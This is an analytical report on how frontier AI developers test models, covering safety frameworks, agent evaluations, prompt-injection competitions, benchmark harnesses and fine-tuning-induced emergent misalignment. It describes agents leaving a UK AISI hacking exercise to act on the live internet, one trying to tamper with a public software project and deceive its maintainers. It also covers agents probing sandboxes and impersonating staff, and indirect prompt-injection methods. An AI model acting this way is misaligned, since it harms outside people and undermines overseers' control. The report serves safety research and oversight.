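OpenAI uses two kinds of capability tests. Every covered model goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated and have thresholds set in advance. "Deep dives" take longer and can include expert red teaming, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. If a model's automated scores stay below the thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group can conclude that the model is not at the High or Critical level and recommend no further action.

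Developers can easily miss a deployment pathway at this stage. Automated tests use a fixed set-up, so they won't show what an expert could do by steering the model for a week, or what happens when the model has access to a company's internal tools. An in-depth evaluation might show this, but developers are less likely to run one when automated scores are low.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, sends its recommendation to the company's leadership, which can reject it. A board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide on any deployment that depends on it. If their case relies heavily on the risk being small compared with what other developers' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some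 directors, must also approve it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

At this last step, a developer may also accept a deployment route for reasons that don't come from testing it. Google DeepMind can take into account that other public models are just as capable and have fewer protections. It can also release a model's weights despite a security shortfall if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

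The consequences of a bad result are less fixed than they used to be. Anthropic's early policies committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as the research institute GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy commits it to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past its automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

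In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking, so it paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further and calls for a halt to all development of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In September, it classed Astra as Critical and released it, apparently without publishing a new framework. OpenAI may regard the controls it described in separate posts as the missing standards, but outsiders have no revised standard to compare those controls with.

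### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a three-stage process that begins well before release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. At each stage, OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards, and asks whether the safeguards are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

In the first stage, research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. It doesn't yet trust the model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend), so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. For frontier training, OpenAI restricts what the model may do inside its sandbox, runs the work in virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

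The second stage is internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work. The model may have access to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the announcement. At this stage OpenAI relies more on alignment, controls in the surrounding system and live monitoring. It watches in particular for the model bypassing security restrictions or sending sensitive information where it shouldn't.

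External deployment, the third stage, is the release to people and organisations outside the company.

OpenAI had good reason not to rely on containment alone. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network's settings for DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It has since built a "control room" that can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of a command.

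The new process covers more than OpenAI's earlier guidelines of 29 September, which dealt only with reinforcement learning and left out both internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The stages also give internal use its own review, which the 2025 framework requires only for some systems. The third stage, however, includes everything from ChatGPT to other firms' products. A single review before it would have to consider each of these routes, or one could be approved based on evidence about another. OpenAI also leaves the Safety Advisory Group's role vague, saying only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

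### What developers report about elicitation

A framework describes what a developer intends to do, and readers have to look in its system cards for what it did. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation for one model each. It used the EU's code of practice as its yardstick. Three developers reported something:

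| Method | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing or attempts | Weapons, hacking and alignment tests | Hacking and AI self-improvement tests | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
| Tools | Weapons and hacking tests | Hacking tests | Hacking tests |
| Scaffolds | Weapons and hacking tests | Used, but tests not specified | Hacking, AI research and deception tests |
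| Helpful-only version | Weapons tests | Used, but tests not specified | None listed |

For Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute's entry was "Not Mentioned".

The number and length of a model's attempts affect what its score means. OpenAI gave GPT-5 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind gave Gemini between 10 and 50. On AI research tasks, Google DeepMind mentioned both 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours. Each comes to about 32 hours, but the shorter runs give a model more fresh starts and the longer runs give it more time to recover from a mistake, so the total alone doesn't show which ability the test measured.

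OpenAI said it used scaffolds and helpful-only versions where relevant, but readers cannot connect them to particular results, so its entries for these methods are less useful than they look. Anthropic's entry for helpful-only versions is narrower but more informative, because it at least links these versions to the weapons tests.

"Not Mentioned" means that a developer's publications don't describe a method, though the developer may still have used it. METR lists Meta among the seven companies whose policies promise elicitation, but Meta may or may not have done this work for Llama 4 without publishing it. Google DeepMind may likewise have tested helpful-only versions without reporting it, or may not have tested them. In either case, outsiders can't use the unreported method as evidence that the model is safe. The comparison covers models from 2025, so it can't show what the same companies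 report now.

Readers can establish that testers skipped something only if the developer admits it. Anthropic's record of policy changes includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had made its models look much weaker than they were, and began to track such gaps. Without the admission, readers of the scores would probably have assumed that Anthropic had used both techniques.

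### Time, cost and proportionate testing

No developer could test every combination of options across the seven dimensions of scope. With only three options per dimension, there would be $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, and testing them one after another, at one day each, would take about six years. These numbers are hypothetical, but a real product range has many more than three sets of tools.

Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio had only a few days with Astra, which left little time to test a second configuration. Changes late in training add to the time pressure, because a developer can rerun automated tests on the final checkpoint but can't easily repeat a laboratory study. Frequent testing also lowers the quality of the tests. Anthropic once had to evaluate its models every three months, and in 2024 it finished three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation.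 It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

Safer test environments can also reduce how much testing developers do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused many evaluations until it could move them to more secure systems, and it moved safety work first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it monitors. On a fixed computing budget, that means about a sixth fewer test runs. Staff are also expected to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which could interrupt a long agent test.

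Secrecy limits both the tests and what outsiders learn from them. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, which is partly why it has no nuclear threshold. Anthropic may remove material from its public Risk Reports to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. It acknowledges each redaction and tries to give a brief reason.

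Developers test in proportion to risk. OpenAI says it can now improve models often, sometimes without a major training run. To keep pace, it runs automated tests widely and saves experts' time for deeper checks. It also reuses safeguards that it has tested on earlier deployments. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify grouping them. Google DeepMind (2025) says it reserves its most rigorous governance and mitigations for the most critical threats.

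Concentrating expert work on the most dangerous configurations is a better policy than giving every minor update the same shallow test. A developer will probably learn more from a month of expert work on one dangerous configuration than from a day on each of 30 harmless ones. But the developer has to know which ones are harmless before testing them. Quick tests can show this only if their results depend on whatever makes a deployment route dangerous. A general benchmark may show that a model has become better at science, but the model will get the same score whether the developer keeps the weights private or publishes them.

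## Agents, tools and scaffolds

A developer can turn a chat model into an agent without changing the model, by adding a scaffold, tools and permissions. The model can then act on people's files or accounts, so a safety test that scores one reply to one prompt covers only a small part of what can go wrong.

### What changes when a model acts in a loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an unpaid invoice in their email and pay it. The scaffold sends the model the request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes out its reasoning and then calls a tool, for example to search the inbox. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. The model opens a message, reads the invoice and calls the payment tool, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais,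 2026), a review of 27 papers, traces this cycle of reasoning, action and observation to ReAct, a 2023 design that still underlies most agents.

A long task gives the model many chances to do harm. If each action has a probability $q$ of being harmful, and actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in $n$ is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance $q$ of any one action going wrong is 0.1%. A single reply then goes wrong one time in a thousand, but a task of 500 actions goes wrong 39% of the time. This calculation treats mistakes as independent, which real ones aren't, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably keep acting on the misunderstanding. Albayaydh and colleagues describe coding agents whose performance declines faster and faster as a conversation gets longer. The agents reread files and repeat failed tool calls.

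An agent also reads text that its user didn't write, such as an invoice from a stranger, and this text reaches the model in much the same way as the user's request. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, a web page or a code comment and hope that the model follows them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

An agent's permissions determine how much harm its mistakes can do. An agent that can only search an inbox might give its user a wrong answer, but if it can also make payments, it might send money to a fraudster. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. A false note saved in March could then affect a payment in May, when the email that caused it is no longer in the model's context.

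The refusal rate on single prompts measures very little of the risk from agents. A request to pay an invoice, for example, is harmless, so the model is right to accept it, and any harm depends on what the model encounters while carrying it out.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for single prompts and for agents separately. On single prompts, the model gave harmless responses only slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, so these results alone would have suggested that the two models behaved similarly. As an agent, however, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, although it also helped most often with legitimate security work.

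### When there is no safe way to comply

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when an agent's task turns out to be unsafe partway through. They took 157 records of agents at work, cut each one off at a risky decision and asked a model for the next thought and action. They varied details of the scenarios to produce 1,249 test items and ran these on 20 models. A panel of three AI models judged whether each action was safe.

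The most useful comparison is between situations with and without a safe way to do what the user asked. A safe path exists if some action would both fulfil the request and avoid the risk. If no action does both, the agent has to do something other than what the user asked to avoid the risk. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a computer to shut down at midnight. The agent finds a video editor running on it in one version and an intensive-care monitor in another.

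| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe path exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general-purpose open-weight | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when no safe path was available. Even the frontier models, which mostly took a safe path when they had one, often failed to stop when they didn't.

The judges accepted refusals as safe, along with most responses that proposed an alternative and many that asked the user a question. When there was no safe path, frontier models most often suggested an alternative, in 27–31% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had different safety rates but refused about equally often, so a tester who counted only refusals would have missed the difference.

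Small changes in oversight can affect whether a model acts safely. Shang and colleagues took 86 cases in which a model had acted safely and removed the chance for anyone to review the action before it took effect. The model then acted unsafely in 45 of them. In one scenario, models had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company, but they sent it once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. This change is realistic because people often use agents so that they don't have to watch them.

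The individual percentages are fairly rough, since a similar, larger panel of AI judges matched the human verdict on 79% of 84 sample actions. The test also covers only one decision, so it can't show whether an agent would later notice its mistake or make it worse. None of the scenarios includes an attacker.

### Instructions from strangers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested how well models resist hostile content. Most of the lead researchers work at Gray Swan, an AI security company, and they collaborated with UK AISI, its US counterpart and several large developers. In the competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

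In the 41 scenarios, agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of content and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint of what had happened. In one, the attacker used a fake marketing email to try to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

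Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate also depended on what the agent was doing. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary tools and 16.2% when it operated a screen. A developer that had tested only ordinary tool use would have badly underestimated the risk when the model operated a screen.

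These percentages are low partly because they count every attempt, including attackers' early experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but attackers succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If attempts were independent, an attacker making 15 attempts would have a 74% chance of at least one success at a success rate of 8.5%, and a 7% chance at a rate of 0.5%.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same effect in an earlier, larger competition. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and roughly 3.4% succeeded. But when the researchers ran a selected set of attacks, a single query made models break their rules on 20–60% of the behaviours tested, and with ten queries the figure was close to 100% for most models.

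The later competition was in some ways easier for attackers than real life, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't adapt to the agent's response as a persistent attacker might. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, unlike many deployed agents. Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and warn against reading them as rates of real attacks.

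They also argue that better training won't be enough. Near-identical versions of one attack worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so the weakness isn't limited to one developer. They recommend limiting agents' powers and keeping untrusted text away from the parts of the system that decide what to do. A test of the model alone can't show whether a product has these protections.

More recent figures cover newer models. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. The worst result was 94.3%, for an open-weight model from Nvidia. Google had the most vulnerable model in the earlier competition, so results like these go out of date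 quickly. (The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the attacks and the way of counting differ.)

### How far the harness moves a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. It provides an unusually clean measurement of how much a harness affects a model's score, though it isn't a safety test. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

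The two harnesses differ mainly in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation gets too long, the system condenses the earlier part, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
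|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the two harnesses is still about 36 points when both run at maximum effort. Astra scored higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost $17,332 on the Provider Adapter and $26,098 on the Standard harness.

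OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument for these settings is sound, because ChatGPT and Codex both use them.

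A benchmark score is easy to misuse when it is reported without its harness. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW's own correction, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

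The same thing could happen with a dangerous capability. If ARC-AGI-3 measured hacking skill and a developer had set its danger line at 80%, Astra would have been below the line with one harness and far above it with the other. A developer making an inability argument therefore has to test with a harness at least as good as the ones its customers will have. The weaker harness lacked features that OpenAI already offers its customers, so a low score with it would have been little evidence of what those customers could do.

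The 36-point difference can't be applied to every dangerous-capability score, because the puzzle games reward a model for remembering what it learned many moves ago, so a harness that preserves its reasoning helps a lot. The same harness helps much less with a short question about laboratory technique. Albayaydh and colleagues found that extra scaffolding doesn't always help, although many of the studies they reviewed used older models. Developers also don't necessarily use a bare harness for their most important tests, as OpenAI's browser attacks with Astra showed. A higher score on a better harness also doesn't show that a model is more willing to do harm.

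### The UK institute's live-internet runs

UK AISI often tests hacking ability under permissive conditions to find out the most that a model can do. In July 2026, one of these capability tests unexpectedly produced evidence about behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge in a simulated network. The test compared two such networks and used seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents left the exercise and took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

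| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The most serious case involved an attempt to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the change. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

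Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again. A single agent took most of these actions in one sustained effort. Some agents also found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. UK AISI thinks this contributed to the behaviour, though agents also acted out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

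AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which would normally block dangerous activity. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time, and nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says the models aren't commercially available in these configurations and there's no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

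The runs therefore provide little evidence about the chatbot an ordinary subscriber uses. They are more relevant to restricted-access versions and to agents used inside laboratories. The institute warns about privileged access and internal research.

An explicit rule might have prevented much of this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that, in a test by Anthropic, recent Claude models reached or looked beyond their sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. The rate was about 2% or lower when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules. UK AISI found a similar effect when it later tested Astra. A customer who writes vague instructions may therefore run a much riskier agent than the one the developer tested.

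Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three similar incidents in October, in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The agents did not obtain any private data.

UK AISI has responded by tightening network controls, adding live monitoring and requiring its staff to justify internet access. These changes are sensible, but restricting an agent's internet access to make testing safer also makes the results weaker evidence about a product that can browse freely.

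### What agent products publish about safety

Most companies that sell agents publish very little about how they tested them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It includes chat products with tools, browsers that act for the user and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. It excludes tools that companies use only internally and products that can only write code.

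| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 |
| Published capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, though another passage in the paper gives the number of such cards as two. All four come from companies that also train the underlying model. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, they were the only ones of the 13 agents the index rates as most autonomous that had published agent safety evaluations.

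The researchers relied on public information, and only four companies sent substantive comments when asked to check their entries, so the counts may miss unpublished tests. The index also counts only information about the agent itself, so a company that relied on the model developer's system card would appear to have none.

But that card may describe a quite different product. ChatGPT Agent asks the user for approval before sensitive steps such as purchases, while Perplexity's Comet browser works on its own once the user starts it. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Comet. The AURA-Eval results suggest that this difference in oversight could matter a great deal, even if both products used the same model.

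### What developers now test, and what remains thin

The largest developers do test agents, and some of their tests are close to real use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, is an early example. It covers a product that combines a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to services such as Google Drive, and it has a section on the risks specific to that product. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards.

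Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and on computer-use tasks. It left out the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the results cover only the model and harness. On every prompt-injection test Anthropic reported, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better.

Developers have also begun to test whether agents stay within their task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test the company built after the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. The system card gives a somewhat higher figure for Sol, perhaps from a different version of the test. But Astra had lapses in a similar test by UK AISI, so its perfect score doesn't extend to every set-up.

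Tests of hostile content are also getting closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes repeated rounds of Gray Swan's competition through August 2026. It also describes a new three-week contest, with large prizes, for attacks on the harnesses that companies use in production. The new contest is an improvement because an attack has to get past the whole product, not just the model.

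UK AISI called agent testing "nascent" in its account of a multi-country testing exercise. Several common uses still get little attention.

Long tasks are one gap in pre-deployment evaluations. AURA-Eval tests an agent's next decision, and the prompt-injection competition tests a single turn. Neither can show what happens on the second day of a project, when an agent may have forgotten a restriction it received on the first. Outside testers often have only a few days with a model, so they can't run many tasks of that length one after another. Astra's attack on a browser took 29 hours, so a two-hour test would have missed it.

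Persistent memory is harder still to test, because the harm can occur in a later session than its cause. A tester would have to plant a false instruction in one session, then check whether the agent acts on it in a new session. The competition required most attacks to stay hidden from the user, but it didn't test what happened after the turn ended, so it can't show how long a hidden instruction would last in an agent's notes.

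Testing agents one at a time can miss dangers that arise when they work together. An agent that rejects an instruction in a suspicious email might accept the same instruction from another agent that has read the email. A harmful task can also be split among agents so that each one's part looks innocent to it. In UK AISI's July runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents used what it had left, although the institute hadn't set up any such collaboration. Research on this is sparse, and only two of the 27 papers in Albayaydh and colleagues' review were mainly about coordination between agents.

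Customers' own scaffolds are perhaps the hardest to cover, because many of them don't exist when the developer runs its tests. Strands Agents claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The claim is unverified, and the two scores may not come from the same games. But if an outside group can get anything like that improvement, a developer can't rely on tests with its own harness to show the most a model can do.

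Two-thirds of the agents in the index also support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, so customers can give an agent abilities that nobody considered during testing. On HubSpot's platform, businesses build agents from templates and decide which actions need approval, although they can't inspect the model. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of the 13 business platforms they examined described optional guardrails but no sandboxing or other containment, which leaves much of the safety work to the customer.

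## Fine-tuning and downloadable weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike building a new scaffold around it. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on past claims letters therefore gets a version that the developer may never have tested.

### What fine-tuning changes, and who controls it

In supervised fine-tuning, the training software adjusts the weights so that the answers in the examples become more likely. Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers instead. Neither method has to touch every weight. A common shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps each original table of weights $W$ and trains only a small correction to it:

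$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two thin tables, $r$ (the rank) sets how thin they are, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain about 524,000, less than 1% as many. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of tuned models, notes that researchers have made models misbehave broadly with even a single rank-1 correction, which would be about 16,000 numbers in this example.

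Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that a little fine-tuning is enough to weaken the refusals a model learned in training. This can happen without the customer intending it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that harmless training data alone raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design.

How much the developer can do about it depends on who is tuning the model, and where:

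| Who tunes the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|
| A customer, through the developer's service | The training method, checks on the customer's data, tests of the tuned model, filters and monitoring during use, and the power to withdraw the model |
| Anyone, on downloaded weights | Only what the developer built into the weights before release |
| An evaluator inside the company, looking for the model's highest capability | Everything, including who can use the tuned version and when to delete it |

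*Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services, assumes that the provider fully controls the training and the customer supplies only the data. The provider can also refuse the customer. OpenAI lists fine-tuning access and the release of weights among the conditions it can vary depending on how much it trusts someone. A firm that downloads a model's weights and modifies the model heavily enough may become its legal provider in the EU, but the original developer does not regain control.

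### Narrow training, broad changes

Weak refusals matter only when somebody asks for something harmful, but fine-tuning can also make a model hostile without such a request. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after they tuned it to write insecure code, gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Its answers included statements that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world, although nothing like this appeared in its training examples. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

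The most striking figure, misaligned answers from the tuned model about 20% of the time, came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was only 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and measured only the difference between the two, because any tuning can make a model somewhat worse. They did this twice for the open-weight models, with different random seeds. Each tuned model then completed 240 neutral sentences, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 tuned on secure code ended the friendship, while the copy tuned on insecure code described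 hunting the person down with a gun.

GPT-4o again became more misaligned, by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 on the sentence test. Only two of the open models did so in both runs:

| Open-weight model | Added misalignment, in points out of 10 (run 1, run 2) | Last checkpoint without a significant effect, out of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06, 4.42 | 8, 8 |
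| Qwen3-235B | 1.02, 1.21 | 24, 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Not significant, 2.06 | Run 2: 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Not significant, 2.29 | Run 2: 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Not significant, 1.00 | Run 2: 32 |

The paper's table lists seven more models without the effect, though its text counts six.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that the effect comes from training for too long. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task and was not yet significantly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early enough to avoid the effect kept at least 90% of what the model had learned.

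Early stopping is a simple remedy, but a customer couldn't copy the stopping point from someone else's training run. Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the random seed changed. The customer would need to save checkpoints and test each one for misalignment. The researchers had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they instead cut the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the task performance. When the researchers used adversarial prompts, however, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

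Another paper, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), found the effect easy to produce but fragile. A few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but a difference in length between the good and bad examples explained most of the cure. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

A model can pass a misalignment test after fine-tuning on one dataset and fail badly after fine-tuning on another. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data.

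*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that a single misalignment rate measures how misaligned a model is but not in what way, so two models with the same rate can misbehave quite differently. The benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of behaviour separately, before and after fine-tuning, and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one.

Before launching a fine-tuning service, a developer should try fine-tuning on many kinds of customer data, including data that looks unremarkable. The safety frameworks don't clearly require this. For example, OpenAI's exemption for its own fine-tuned versions of a model below the High level lapses only if there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability. Emergent misalignment may not meet that condition, because it changes a model's behaviour and can make it hostile without making it more capable.

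### What a fine-tuning service can catch

A provider's most obvious defence is to screen the customer's training data, which should stop someone who uploads thousands of weapons questions with helpful answers. But *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that data can weaken a model's safety without being overtly harmful, and a filter won't catch such data. Examples of insecure code, for instance, can each look like ordinary programming work. The paper also warns against checking only whether the tuned model does its new job well, since it can do so even after losing its safety training.

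A provider can also change the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method called inoculation prompting, which cut emergent misalignment from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, though targeted prompts brought much of it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three mitigations that developers use in production. They reduced misalignment, but they also made some of it appear only when the prompt contained particular cues, some of them harmless. A provider that tested such a model with a standard list of questions might pass it, and a customer whose prompts happened to contain a cue would then get misaligned behaviour.

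Most of this research uses open models that the researchers fine-tune themselves, so it's hard to say how well today's fine-tuning services handle these risks. The GPT-4o replication is an exception, but it used the August 2024 version of the model.

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a tuned model lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. The notice doesn't give safety as a reason. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will remain in use for some time after the service closes. The change doesn't affect weights that people have already downloaded, including OpenAI's own open weights.

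### OpenAI's attack on its own open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

Earlier open releases often came with tests of whether the released version refused harmful requests, but someone with the weights can train those refusals away. One of OpenAI's biology tests, which requires long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, shows how misleading refusal tests can be. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%.

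The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse close to zero requests, without harming its general ability. They then made two specialised versions. They trained one to search the web while working through biology problems, using public and internal datasets, and the other on 264 hacking challenges with a terminal and a browser.

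They compared these versions with the strongest open-weight models of the time and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level.

| Tests | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the strongest, though some differences were within the noise |
| SecureBio's biology tests | About the same on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |
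| Hacking tests | Level or worse | No comparison |

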